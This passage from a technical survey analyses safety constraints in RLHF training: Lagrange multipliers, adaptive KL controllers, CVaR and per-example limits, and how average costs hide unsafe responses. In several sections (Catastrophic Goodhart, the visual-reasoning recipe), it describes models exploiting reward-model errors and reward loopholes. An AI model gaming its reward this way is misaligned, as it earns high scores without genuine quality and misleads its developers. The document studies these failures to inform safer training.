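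### Multipliers for a finished model

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) applies a calculated multiplier, λ, without changing the model. In the best-performing form of the method, the language model writes 20 responses to a prompt and software returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. LARA calculates λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B at increasingly strict limits.

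| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | cannot be met |

The first two limits have no effect, so λ is zero, as complementary slackness requires. Near the strictest achievable limit, reducing the cost by another 0.14 takes a tenfold increase in λ.

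For the main tests, the limit was −4 for the Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model of similar size, because the Llama model already had a low average cost. The cost models learned only from comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that gave zero a meaning in Safe RLHF, so each limit is relative to the scores it was chosen from and the two can't be compared as levels of safety.

A Llama model with λ = 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, according to separate reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. GPT-4o-mini's ratings, however, barely changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge the two qualities. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. This is plausible, but the result would look the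 same if λ mainly selected responses that this family of cost models happens to score well. Human ratings could distinguish the two explanations.

Under both judges, Safe RLHF had the best balance of the methods tested. This result is somewhat more credible because it comes from researchers promoting a competing method. But Safe RLHF did worse than the proposed methods in the tests by Huang and colleagues and in the GAPO experiments. The models, limits and judges differed each time, so these comparisons don't establish a general ranking.

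LARA's developers warn that λ may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from what users send. They suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the calibration set and using one of the higher resulting values. This guards against an unlucky sample, but if a type of harmful request is missing from the calibration set, it will be missing from every resample too.

### DPO with a changing multiplier

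DPO normally needs preferences that reflect the whole objective. People compare responses for helpfulness and for harm, but nobody ranks them by reward minus λ times cost, and the ranking would change with every update of λ. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid this problem by rearranging the formula for the best policy. For two responses to the same prompt,

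difference in cost = (difference in reward − β × difference in log ratio) / λ

The log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Their method first trains one model by ordinary DPO on the helpfulness preferences and uses its log ratios to calculate the differences in reward. It then trains a second model on the harm preferences, adjusting that model's log ratios so that the formula predicts which response people found more harmful. The method repeats this second step as λ changes.

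This method saves memory by using two trained models instead of the three in Safe RLHF (reward model, cost model and language model). But the formula divides by λ, so λ can't be zero, which is the correct value when the model meets its limit without a penalty. Du and colleagues report that, on safety and truthfulness datasets, their method does better than one earlier method that needs the correct multiplier in advance, and about as well as a variant of that earlier method.

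They also object to that earlier method's guarantee, which includes an error term for the gap between the multiplier used and the correct one. This gap has no upper bound, so the guarantee is meaningless if the fixed λ is badly chosen. Huang and colleagues found a different weakness in another DPO-based method from 2024. Its update rule doesn't stop λ from falling below zero, so λ can become negative if the safety constraint is met with room to spare for many updates.

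Li and colleagues, whose optimistic updates reduce oscillation, divide a language model's objectives into soft objectives, such as style, and hard requirements. The developer could give the soft objectives fixed weights, while each hard requirement has its own multiplier. The developer can then rebalance the soft objectives without directly lowering the weight on safety, although the safety multiplier may have to rise to keep the requirement satisfied. Their language-model experiment uses large step sizes, so it tests stability under harsh conditions more than performance in ordinary training.

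### What AI companies have disclosed

AI companies have published little about how they weigh safety against helpfulness in training. Dai and colleagues cited Meta's Llama 2 as an example of balancing the two with weights that must be adjusted by hand. But Meta's 2023 report describes something closer to switching between two scores. The model trained on the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the response's safety score was below a threshold, and on the helpfulness score otherwise.

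OpenAI's 2024 paper on rule-based rewards describes a weighted sum of simple checks on each response. A language model checks, for example, whether the response contains a refusal or sounds judgmental. OpenAI fitted the weights to examples of better and worse responses before reinforcement learning started, then added the weighted sum to an ordinary helpfulness score. As with the methods that calculate λ in advance, the weights can't drift during training, but they depend on the examples used to fit them.

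In its 2025 paper on safe completions, OpenAI multiplied the safety and helpfulness scores instead of adding them. This leaves no coefficient to tune, and a response with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. But a response with a safety score of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 1 gets the same reward as one with the scores reversed, so greater helpfulness can still make up for partial harm.

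None of these three designs has a multiplier that responds to a cost limit. The experiments with such multipliers used research models like GPT-2, Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

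## Adaptive KL controllers and what their target protects

Software can also tune β, the weight on the KL penalty, by comparing the measured KL divergence with a target. Two rules share the name "adaptive KL". One controls how far the model moves in a single update, and the other controls how far it ends up from the reference model.

### Control of each step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the per-step rule as an option within PPO. PPO trains several times on the same batch of experience, which becomes misleading if the policy changes too much in the meantime. The rule therefore penalizes the KL divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it. At the end of the update, software compares this divergence with the target:

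- If it is below the target divided by 1.5, β halves.
- If it is above 1.5 times the target, β doubles.
- Otherwise β stays the same.

The new β applies from the next update, so a value ten times too low recovers in three or four updates. Schulman and colleagues chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb, and report that the results weren't very sensitive to these numbers or to the starting value of β.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The adaptive rule scored between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the target, and fixed values of β scored between 0.62 and 0.72. Clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage, scored highest, reaching 0.82 at a setting of 20%. With neither a penalty nor clipping, the score was −0.39.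 Some control of step size was necessary, but adapting β gained little over a well-chosen fixed value.

The size of the KL target affects accuracy. *LoGRA* (2026) set a KL budget for each update of a language model and measured accuracy late in training. Accuracy was 71.0% with a small constant budget, 70.3% with no KL control, and 63.4% with a budget ten times larger than the small one. Each setting had two runs, so the 0.7-point difference between the small budget and no control may be due to chance.

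Small steps can still add up to a large distance. Suppose a policy is a bell curve of fixed width, and each update shifts its centre in the same direction, with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats between the old and new policies. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the formula uses natural logarithms.) The divergence between two curves of the same width grows with the square of the distance between their centres. After 100 updates that each meet their target, the policy is therefore 100 nats from where it started.

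### Control of the total distance

Ziegler and colleagues instead controlled the KL divergence from the frozen reference model. Their rule is

error = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Each update changes β by at most 2%. At that rate, halving β takes about 34 updates and raising it tenfold takes about 116. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same rule with 0.2 in place of 0.1, which cuts these figures to about 17 and 59. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, a run used two million responses in batches of 1,024. If β changes once per batch, raising it tenfold at 2% per update takes about 6% of the run.

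Because of the cut-off, β also rises no faster for a large excess than for a moderate one. With a target of 10 nats, it rises by 2% whether the measured KL is 12 or 100 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller, but the error determines how much β changes, not its value. The logarithm of β is therefore a running total of past errors, so β responds with a delay, as in dual ascent. If the KL stays well below the target for 200 updates, β falls to less than 2% of its starting value. Restoring it then takes just over 200 updates at the maximum rate of increase. The rule also sets no lower limit on β.

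The targets in these experiments were 10 nats for cheerful story continuations and 6 nats for vivid ones. At 10 nats, a response from the trained model is typically about 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the reference model. For summarization, the same researchers kept β fixed at 0.1 or 0.03, depending on the dataset.

### Targets and limits

When the KL between the model and the reference is below the target, Ziegler and colleagues' rule lowers β until the KL rises to the target.

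Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that typical responses from the reference model had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the best policy for a given β has an average score of 1/β and a KL of 1/(2β²). At β = 0.5, the KL is 2 nats and the average score is 2. With a target of 10 nats, the controller would lower β to 0.22, which raises the average score to 4.5. Whether the responses are any better depends on whether the reward model is still accurate that far from the reference model, but the controller lowers β in either case.

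With an inequality, KL ≤ 10, a model at 2 nats is within the limit and need not use the other 8. Whether it stays at 2 depends on how the software enforces the inequality. A Lagrange multiplier that supplies the whole penalty would also fall while the KL is below 10, and the model would normally end up at the limit because the reward score usually keeps rising with distance. To leave the allowance unused, a developer could keep a fixed β of 0.5 and add a multiplier that is positive only when needed to enforce the limit. In this example, the model would then stay at 2 nats.

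### Entropy in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in robotics, applies the same device to entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Its objective is the reward plus α times the entropy, where α is called the temperature. Entropy is closely related to KL divergence. For a policy that chooses among n actions,

KL from the uniform policy = ln n − entropy

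so a minimum entropy is the same as a maximum distance from choosing completely at random.

In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tuned the temperature α automatically because its right value, like that of λ, depends on the size of the rewards. They required the average entropy to stay at or above a minimum and derived a dual ascent rule that raises α when the entropy is below the minimum and lowers it when the entropy is above. On simulated robots, this worked about as well as tuning α by hand for each task.

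The rule requires only that entropy stay at or above a minimum, but it tends to hold entropy at that minimum. Haarnoja and colleagues expected this, because the policy with the highest reward usually involves no randomness, so training reduces entropy wherever it can. Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, objects that this defeats the algorithm's purpose, which was to keep as much randomness as the task permits. In theory, entropy can stay above the minimum once α reaches zero, but in Kobayashi's simulations it mostly settled at the minimum.

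Kobayashi's solution trains a second network to output a margin for each state, and the temperature rule targets the minimum entropy plus this margin. If the entropy differs from this sum by more than a small tolerance, training adjusts the margin to close the gap. Otherwise it slowly shrinks the margin, and more slowly when α is small. The modified algorithm mostly kept entropy higher, and the simulated robots coped better with adversarial disturbances. A safety limit has the same problem if the designer wants the model to stay well within it when possible, because the standard update removes any margin that reduces reward.

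### Distance and harm

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the KL penalty to keep the model where the reward model is accurate, to keep the output varied and, in their style tasks, to keep it coherent and on topic. None of these purposes concerns harm directly. A KL penalty helps preserve safe behaviour only if the reference model already behaves safely, and even then behaviour can change a lot while the KL divergence stays small.

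Suppose the reference model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time and otherwise refuses. Raising compliance to 10% adds only 0.14 nats of KL on that prompt. If such prompts make up 1% of the training data, the average KL rises by 0.0014 nats, which is too small to meaningfully affect a controller with a target of 6 or 10 nats. By contrast, if the model learns to open every answer with a harmless greeting that the reference model uses once in a thousand answers, the KL rises by 6.9 nats. *HarmRLVR* (2025) found that models trained on harmful objectives can become much more harmful while their KL from the original model stays low.

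KL is a better guide to whether the reward model is still reliable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a controlled study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, first released in 2022, that showed this. As a model moved away from its starting point, its score from the reward model used in training kept rising, while its score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for true quality, rose and then fell. A KL target set near this peak would protect quality. If the target is beyond the peak, the controller lowers β and pushes the model past the peak.

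### Reward errors with heavy tails

A low KL doesn't always keep a model away from the reward model's mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail completely when the scores of the reference model's responses have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme scores become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. In that case, however high the average score and however small the KL limit, as long as the limit is above zero, some policy reaches that score within that limit.

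The proof constructs such a policy, which almost always behaves like the reference model but occasionally gives a response with a very high score. If scores above t appear with probability 10/t, they add at least about 10 to the average. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the reference model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ.

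| Score threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the required KL divergence drops toward zero as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme responses, while with the light tail it stays near 10 nats. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model and true quality has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model can earn an enormous reward and still be no better than the reference model on average.

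A KL controller would make this worse. In the last row of the table, about nine out of ten batches of 1,024 responses contain no extreme response, so the measured KL is practically zero. In a batch that contains one, it would be about 0.025 nats. Both values are far below a target of several nats, so β falls by 2% at every update. The usual KL estimate, the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, is correct on average here, but most batches contain no example of the exploit.

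The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL are more likely to grow together. They are more pessimistic about controllers that hold the KL at a fixed value, because they argue that a policy can then get more reward by giving up quality elsewhere to make its exploits more extreme. They consider this outcome likely based on a simple model, but they have not proven it.

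They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without bound as β approaches zero. Capping the reward also rules out the catastrophic case, but it can distort the goal if the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as with the profits of an automated stock trader.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model scored unusually high. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time, its KL would be 13.35 nats and its average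 reward would rise by less than 0.03. The exploit in the theorem is therefore not a practical concern for that text, although a stronger search might find text that works better.

Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee good results either, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton still saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent, so training toward high error may also favour features that make the text worse. They also mention that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavy-tailed errors. In either case, they conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

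### Similar distances with different outcomes

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained language models of three sizes to summarize online posts. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so the objective no longer included a reference model. With a low learning rate, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without collapsing. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached similar KL values, but its reward rose while its summaries got worse. It did not beat the model it started from at any entropy setting they tried.

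A KL target that suits one model may therefore be too loose for another. Model size alone isn't a simple way to choose the target, since the middle-sized model did worst. But each setting had only one run, so some of this difference may be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries, and the study didn't measure harm.

Runs with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate ten times higher. Çağatan and Akgün explain this by how the two terms respond to drift. As the model moves away, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus also grows, because it rewards responses the model considers unlikely, so nothing pulls the model back. PPO's clipping limits each step but not the total distance. When they tightened it on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, even a range of 0.0001 didn't prevent growing drift and an eventual loss of quality.

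### Recipes that adapt, fix or drop the penalty

Recent training recipes handle KL very differently. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training models to reason, drops the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a program that checks the final answer, scoring 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. This removes much of the original reason for the penalty, because the model no longer has to stay in the range where a learned reward model is accurate.

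Other researchers found that they still needed the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing it easily caused training to collapse, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. The paper's simple reward rules also had loopholes. The model sometimes left its reasoning section empty, and after the developers added a reward for length, some outputs repeated the empty sections. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical objection to setting β to zero. The objective then no longer refers to the original model, so training may erase abilities that the reward doesn't test.

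Some recipes keep the penalty but replace the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that over a long run, the KL term can come to dominate the loss and slow learning, so it periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same at regular intervals. The penalty then applies only to movement since the last replacement, so total distance can build up as it does under PPO's per-step rule. In the bell-curve example, ten periods of 1 nat each, all in the same direction, leave the model 100 nats from the original reference. If that reference was the model with the safety training, the penalty no longer pulls the model back toward it.

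Adaptive targets are still in use, including outside chatbots. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by an exponential function of the gap between KL and target. *Pixelis* (2026), a system for reasoning about images, uses a PID controller with a target of 0.15 nats per token (a token is a word or part of a word). A per-token target allows more total KL in longer responses. This one allows 3.6 nats over 24 tokens, the length of Ziegler and colleagues' continuations, and 150 nats over 1,000 tokens. A controller that sums the KL over each response would instead raise β when responses get longer, even if the KL per token hasn't changed.

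Other methods adapt the coefficient without a KL target. *expo* (2026) sets it according to the model's accuracy on the current batch. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) moves it up or down depending on whether the average training reward is positive or negative. Both keep the coefficient within a fixed range, but neither adjusts it based on KL divergence or harm.

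Training libraries leave much of this choice to the developer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives the KL penalty settings in three popular libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and notes that a fourth, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss. Some safety research uses a fixed coefficient. For example, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) set β to 0.01 and measured distance from the initial model throughout.

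The arguments for and against the KL penalty mostly concern stability and accuracy, and the evidence about safety is indirect. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after reasoning training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also warns that reasoning training can weaken safety. But both papers compare models before and after training, not runs with and without the penalty, so they don't show that dropping it caused the harm.

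Keeping the penalty might not have prevented it either. Training software measures KL on the prompts in the training set. If these are all mathematics problems, the penalty doesn't directly measure changes in how the model answers dangerous requests. The penalty can register a loss of refusals only if the training set includes prompts that the model should refuse. Even then, the average KL may hide the change unless the software measures KL on those prompts separately.

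## Averages that hide unsafe responses

An average cost can hide unsafe behaviour, just as an average KL divergence can. A Lagrange multiplier depends on a single number, usually the mean cost over a batch, regardless of how the cost varies between individual responses.

Suppose the limit is 0 and, as in Safe RLHF, a cost of zero also marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The model answers 95% of prompts safely, at a cost of −1 each. The other 5% are hard prompts, and it answers every one of them unsafely, at a cost of +5. The mean cost is

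0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.70

so λ falls, although the model has failed on every hard prompt. The mean doesn't reach zero until one response in six is unsafe. If the safe responses become safer still, the constraint gets looser: at a cost of −5 each, half of all responses could be unsafe.

Different prompts can also change λ while the model stays the same. The table uses dual ascent with a step size of 0.1.

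| Share of hard prompts | Mean cost | Change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.70 | −0.07 |
| 10% | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| 1 in 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 50% | 2.00 | +0.20 |

Suppose a quarter of the training prompts are hard, and a developer doubles the training set by adding cooking questions. The share of hard prompts drops to 12.5%, the mean cost goes from 0.50 to −0.25, and λ starts to fall.

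If the designer only wanted a low average, this is slack and λ should fall, but if the designer wanted the model to handle dangerous requests safely, it is drift toward the easy objective. An exact cost measurement and a perfectly damped multiplier would not prevent that drift, because the constraint permits it.

A stricter limit helps only for a while. With a limit of −0.9, at most 1.7% of responses in the example can be unsafe. But if the safe responses then move from −1 to −2, up to 15.7% can be unsafe.

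### Safety compensation and the rectified penalty

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. It occurs when very low costs on some prompts offset unsafe responses to others. In their smallest example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe. They call such a model "expected safe" and reserve "critically safe" for a model whose every response to every prompt in the dataset has a cost of zero or less.

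To see whether compensation occurs in training, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, chosen so that the model's mean cost started above, near or below the limit. On the set where it started below the limit, nearly half of the responses were unsafe, and Safe RLHF made the model no safer. In the last steps of fine-tuning, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under their method.

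That method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part, max(0, cost), before averaging. A safe response counts as zero no matter how safe it is. In the example with 5% hard prompts, the average becomes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and it stays there even if the safe responses improve from −1 to −5. The prompt mix can still change the size of this average but can't push it below zero, so λ never falls.

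PPO needs an extra step to use this idea because it trains on advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response was than expected. A response can be less harmful than expected and still be unsafe, so the positive part of the advantage would pick out the wrong responses. RePO therefore splits each batch by the original cost scores. It trains the model for reward alone on the safe responses, and uses Safe RLHF's weighted mix of reward and cost only on the unsafe ones, where Safe RLHF applies it to the whole batch. Because the penalty applies only to unsafe responses, it gives the model no incentive to make a safe answer more cautious.

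Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a variant of DPO that also limits the average cost. Changes in helpfulness are relative to the starting model.

| Model and training | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
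| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, start | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

When Safe RLHF was applied to Llama3.2-3B, almost a quarter of the responses were unsafe, but the safe responses compensated for them and the mean cost was far below the limit of zero.

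It is harder to tell how much of RePO's advantage comes from the rectified penalty. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of that one change, but on Llama3.2-3B the RePO run also used a learning rate two and a half times as high and scaled its reward term down to 5%, which by itself favours safety. RePO's mean cost there was also much lower, so a stricter limit on mean cost might have produced part of the gain. On Alpaca-7B the mean costs were close, and RePO still produced less than half as many unsafe responses (3.9% compared with 9.4%). However, the Safe RLHF model in that comparison was the one Dai's group had published, not a matched run.

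GPT-4o is the more independent judge, because the cost model that scored the results also supplied the costs during training. GPT-4o rated responses to about 500 prompts, mostly from other datasets covering hate speech, physical dangers, controversial topics and malicious instructions. Its safety rates therefore differ from the cost model's because of different prompts as well as different standards. GPT-4o also ranked RePO first on both Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, but it judged that 28% of RePO's responses on Alpaca-7B were not safe. Both of these language models are small and old, dating from 2023 and 2024 respectively.

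### What other constraints guarantee

Other researchers apply the limit to different quantities. The table shows how several such constraints apply to the example, in which 5% of responses have a cost of +5 and the rest have a cost of −1.

| Constraint | Value in the example | What a model that meets it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 0 | −0.70 (met) | a safe average |
| Mean positive part equal to 0 | 0.25 (broken) | no unsafe responses |
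| Unsafe share at most 1% | 5% (broken) | at most 1% unsafe, however severe |
| Mean cost at most 0 in each category | +5 if the hard prompts form one category (broken) | a safe average within each category |
| Cost at most 0 on each prompt | broken on 5% of prompts | safe responses to all those prompts |
| Mean of the worst 5% at most 0 | +5 (broken) | fewer than 5% unsafe |

These guarantees cover the prompts and scores on which the software checks the constraint. They extend to other prompts only as far as the model generalizes.

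**Violation rates.** If each unsafe response counts as 1 and each safe response as 0, no response can score below zero and offset another. The limit is then the highest share of responses that may be unsafe. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, used a closely related measure, the probability that a response gives real help with a harmful request, to train a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The method used one limit and multiplier for harmful assistance on harmful prompts and another pair for refusals on benign prompts. Adding benign prompts can't dilute the harm rate, because it is averaged over harmful prompts only.

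In one series of runs, the model gave harmful responses to 12.2% of new adversarial prompts without a limit, and to 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% with limits of 20%, 10% and 5%. Under the 20% limit, λ rose to 0.98, then fell to zero and stayed there from step 53 of 80. The limit was slack by the designer's own standard, because the model met it on new prompts too. The effect varied between runs, and the 10% limit made almost no difference with one of three random seeds.

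A rate is still an average over prompts, so it can hide kinds of attack that succeed more often. The best version of Han's method, which also corrects the scorer and the way the penalty enters the update, cut harmful responses from 8.9% to 4.8% overall. But the rate was more than twice as high for some attacks, at 10.1% on image-based attacks from one collection and 12.8% on a separate benchmark that hides the harmful intent in optimized images.

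Counting violations also ignores how severe they are. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on controlling errors during generation, notes that a yes-or-no measure counts a minor factual error the same as an unsafe instruction. It suggests limiting the probability that severity exceeds a threshold, or using several costs ranked by importance.

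**Limits per category.** Suppose 2% of prompts concern self-harm, and the model answers all of them unsafely and all other prompts safely. The model meets an overall limit of 2% unsafe responses, but its 100% rate on self-harm prompts is 50 times a separate 2% limit for that category. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) cites one method, CAT-DPO, that sets constraints for categories of unsafe content.

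The categories also have to be narrow enough that averaging within one doesn't hide a problem. *MultiRisk* (2025) enforces three limits at once on responses from the Alpaca model, using score thresholds instead of a training penalty. One of its scores averages three probabilities, one each for the response containing material on violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. A response with probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.6 scores only 0.2.

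Hounie and colleagues use pointwise constraints, which give every training example its own limit and multiplier. In the example with 5% hard prompts, the multipliers on the hard prompts would rise and those on the easy ones would fall to zero, whereas a single λ gives both groups the same weight.

Their safety experiment fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on fixed examples, without reinforcement learning. The objective kept the model close to a helpful but unsafe one. The constraints required the probability of a standard refusal to stay above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe prompt. An augmented Lagrangian method updated the multipliers on these constraints. The table shows results on test data, with the constraint violation averaged over the worst 5% of cases.

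| Training | Violation in the worst 5% | KL from the helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit on each example | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The pointwise version thus had smaller violations and stayed closer to the helpful model. On a separate set of prompts, a cost model from the Safe RLHF project rated 96% of the pointwise version's responses harmless, compared with 53% and 78% for two settings of the average limit. The setting that scored 78% varied by 30 points between runs and moved the model about 25 times as far as the pointwise version did.

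Hounie and colleagues also tested whether simpler changes would have the same effect, using a task in which a model ranks search results. Tightening the average limit left the largest violations in place. Raising a fixed penalty reduced the moderate violations but hardly changed the worst. These results agree with the arithmetic of the example, though a ranking task is only indirect evidence about harmful text.

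### Limits on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance, is the average over the worst cases. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the definition for costs. For a chosen fraction ε,

CVaR_ε = (1/ε) × ∫ Q(τ) dτ, from τ = 1 − ε to 1

where Q(τ) is the cost that a fraction τ of outcomes don't exceed. The safety constraint is then CVaR_ε ≤ limit.

In the example, the worst 5% of responses all cost +5, so the CVaR at 5% is 5. The worst 10% include some safe responses, which lower the average to 2. The CVaR is zero at 30%, and at 100% it is the ordinary mean, −0.70. So if the fraction ε is too large, safe responses can again offset unsafe ones. But whenever the CVaR is at or below zero, the share of unsafe responses must be smaller than ε, because otherwise the worst cases would all be unsafe and their average would be positive. Unlike a violation rate,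 CVaR also takes severity into account.

The protection a worst-case measure gives depends on which responses the worst cases are drawn from. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, maximize the CVaR of the reward instead of setting a limit. They take the worst fraction of the possible responses to each prompt separately, then average over prompts. This guards against a rare bad answer to a prompt that the model usually handles well, but not against a prompt that always gets a bad answer. If every response to a hard prompt has a cost of +5 and every response to an easy one has a cost of −1, the average is again −0.70.

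Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method, which trains on a fixed fraction of responses, taken from the worst, on a 70-million-parameter model. Training on the worst 90% gave an average cost of −5.57 in the worst fifth of responses, while training on the worst 10% gave −8.48. Their own method lets the user choose the fraction after training, with results close to those of separately trained models. Safety can also lose weight through this setting, since anyone with access to it can choose a larger fraction. Liu and colleagues recommend restricting the setting to a tested range and logging changes.

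*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole cost distributions. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the trained model and a reference model from lowest to highest and measures how much the trained model improves on the reference at each position. A multiplier enforces a minimum total improvement, and the developer decides how much each position counts toward that total. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a version of CVaR.

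In experiments that trained Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds per setting, the cost model rated 97% of the CVaR version's responses safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. But the CVaR version had the higher mean cost, so a developer who compared only the means would have picked Safe RLHF, which produced unsafe responses more often.

The weighting is essential because RAD's constraint counts improvements but doesn't subtract deteriorations. With equal weights, a model could satisfy it by making safe responses much safer while the worst ones got worse. Chittepu and colleagues expect these deteriorations to shrink during training, but the constraint doesn't rule them out. The equal-weight version averaged 92% safe responses, no better than Safe RLHF, with a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds. A version that concentrated on a single position averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of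 10 points.

The CVaR version's advantage was also small on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini chose the CVaR version's response over Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases, chose Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, and rated the rest as ties. Both percentages varied by more than six points between seeds.

### Objections to stricter constraints

A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so a strict constraint, which allows no unsafe responses, is nearly impossible to satisfy. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that strict constraints may fail Slater's condition, which requires a policy strictly below the limit. With rectified costs and a limit of zero, the condition always fails because an average of positive parts can't be negative. The theory then no longer guarantees a finite multiplier. Raising the limit slightly satisfies the condition if some policy can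 get below the new limit. With a limit of 0.01, for example, one response in 500 could have a cost of +5.

Hounie and colleagues instead let training loosen individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the loosening. They prefer this to ignoring a fixed share of violations, because the ignored violations could be arbitrarily severe. However, a low penalty for loosening can undo much of what the pointwise limits achieved. The share of harmless responses fell from 96% to 77% at the higher of two penalties and to 60% at the lower one, but the model stayed closer to the helpful model.

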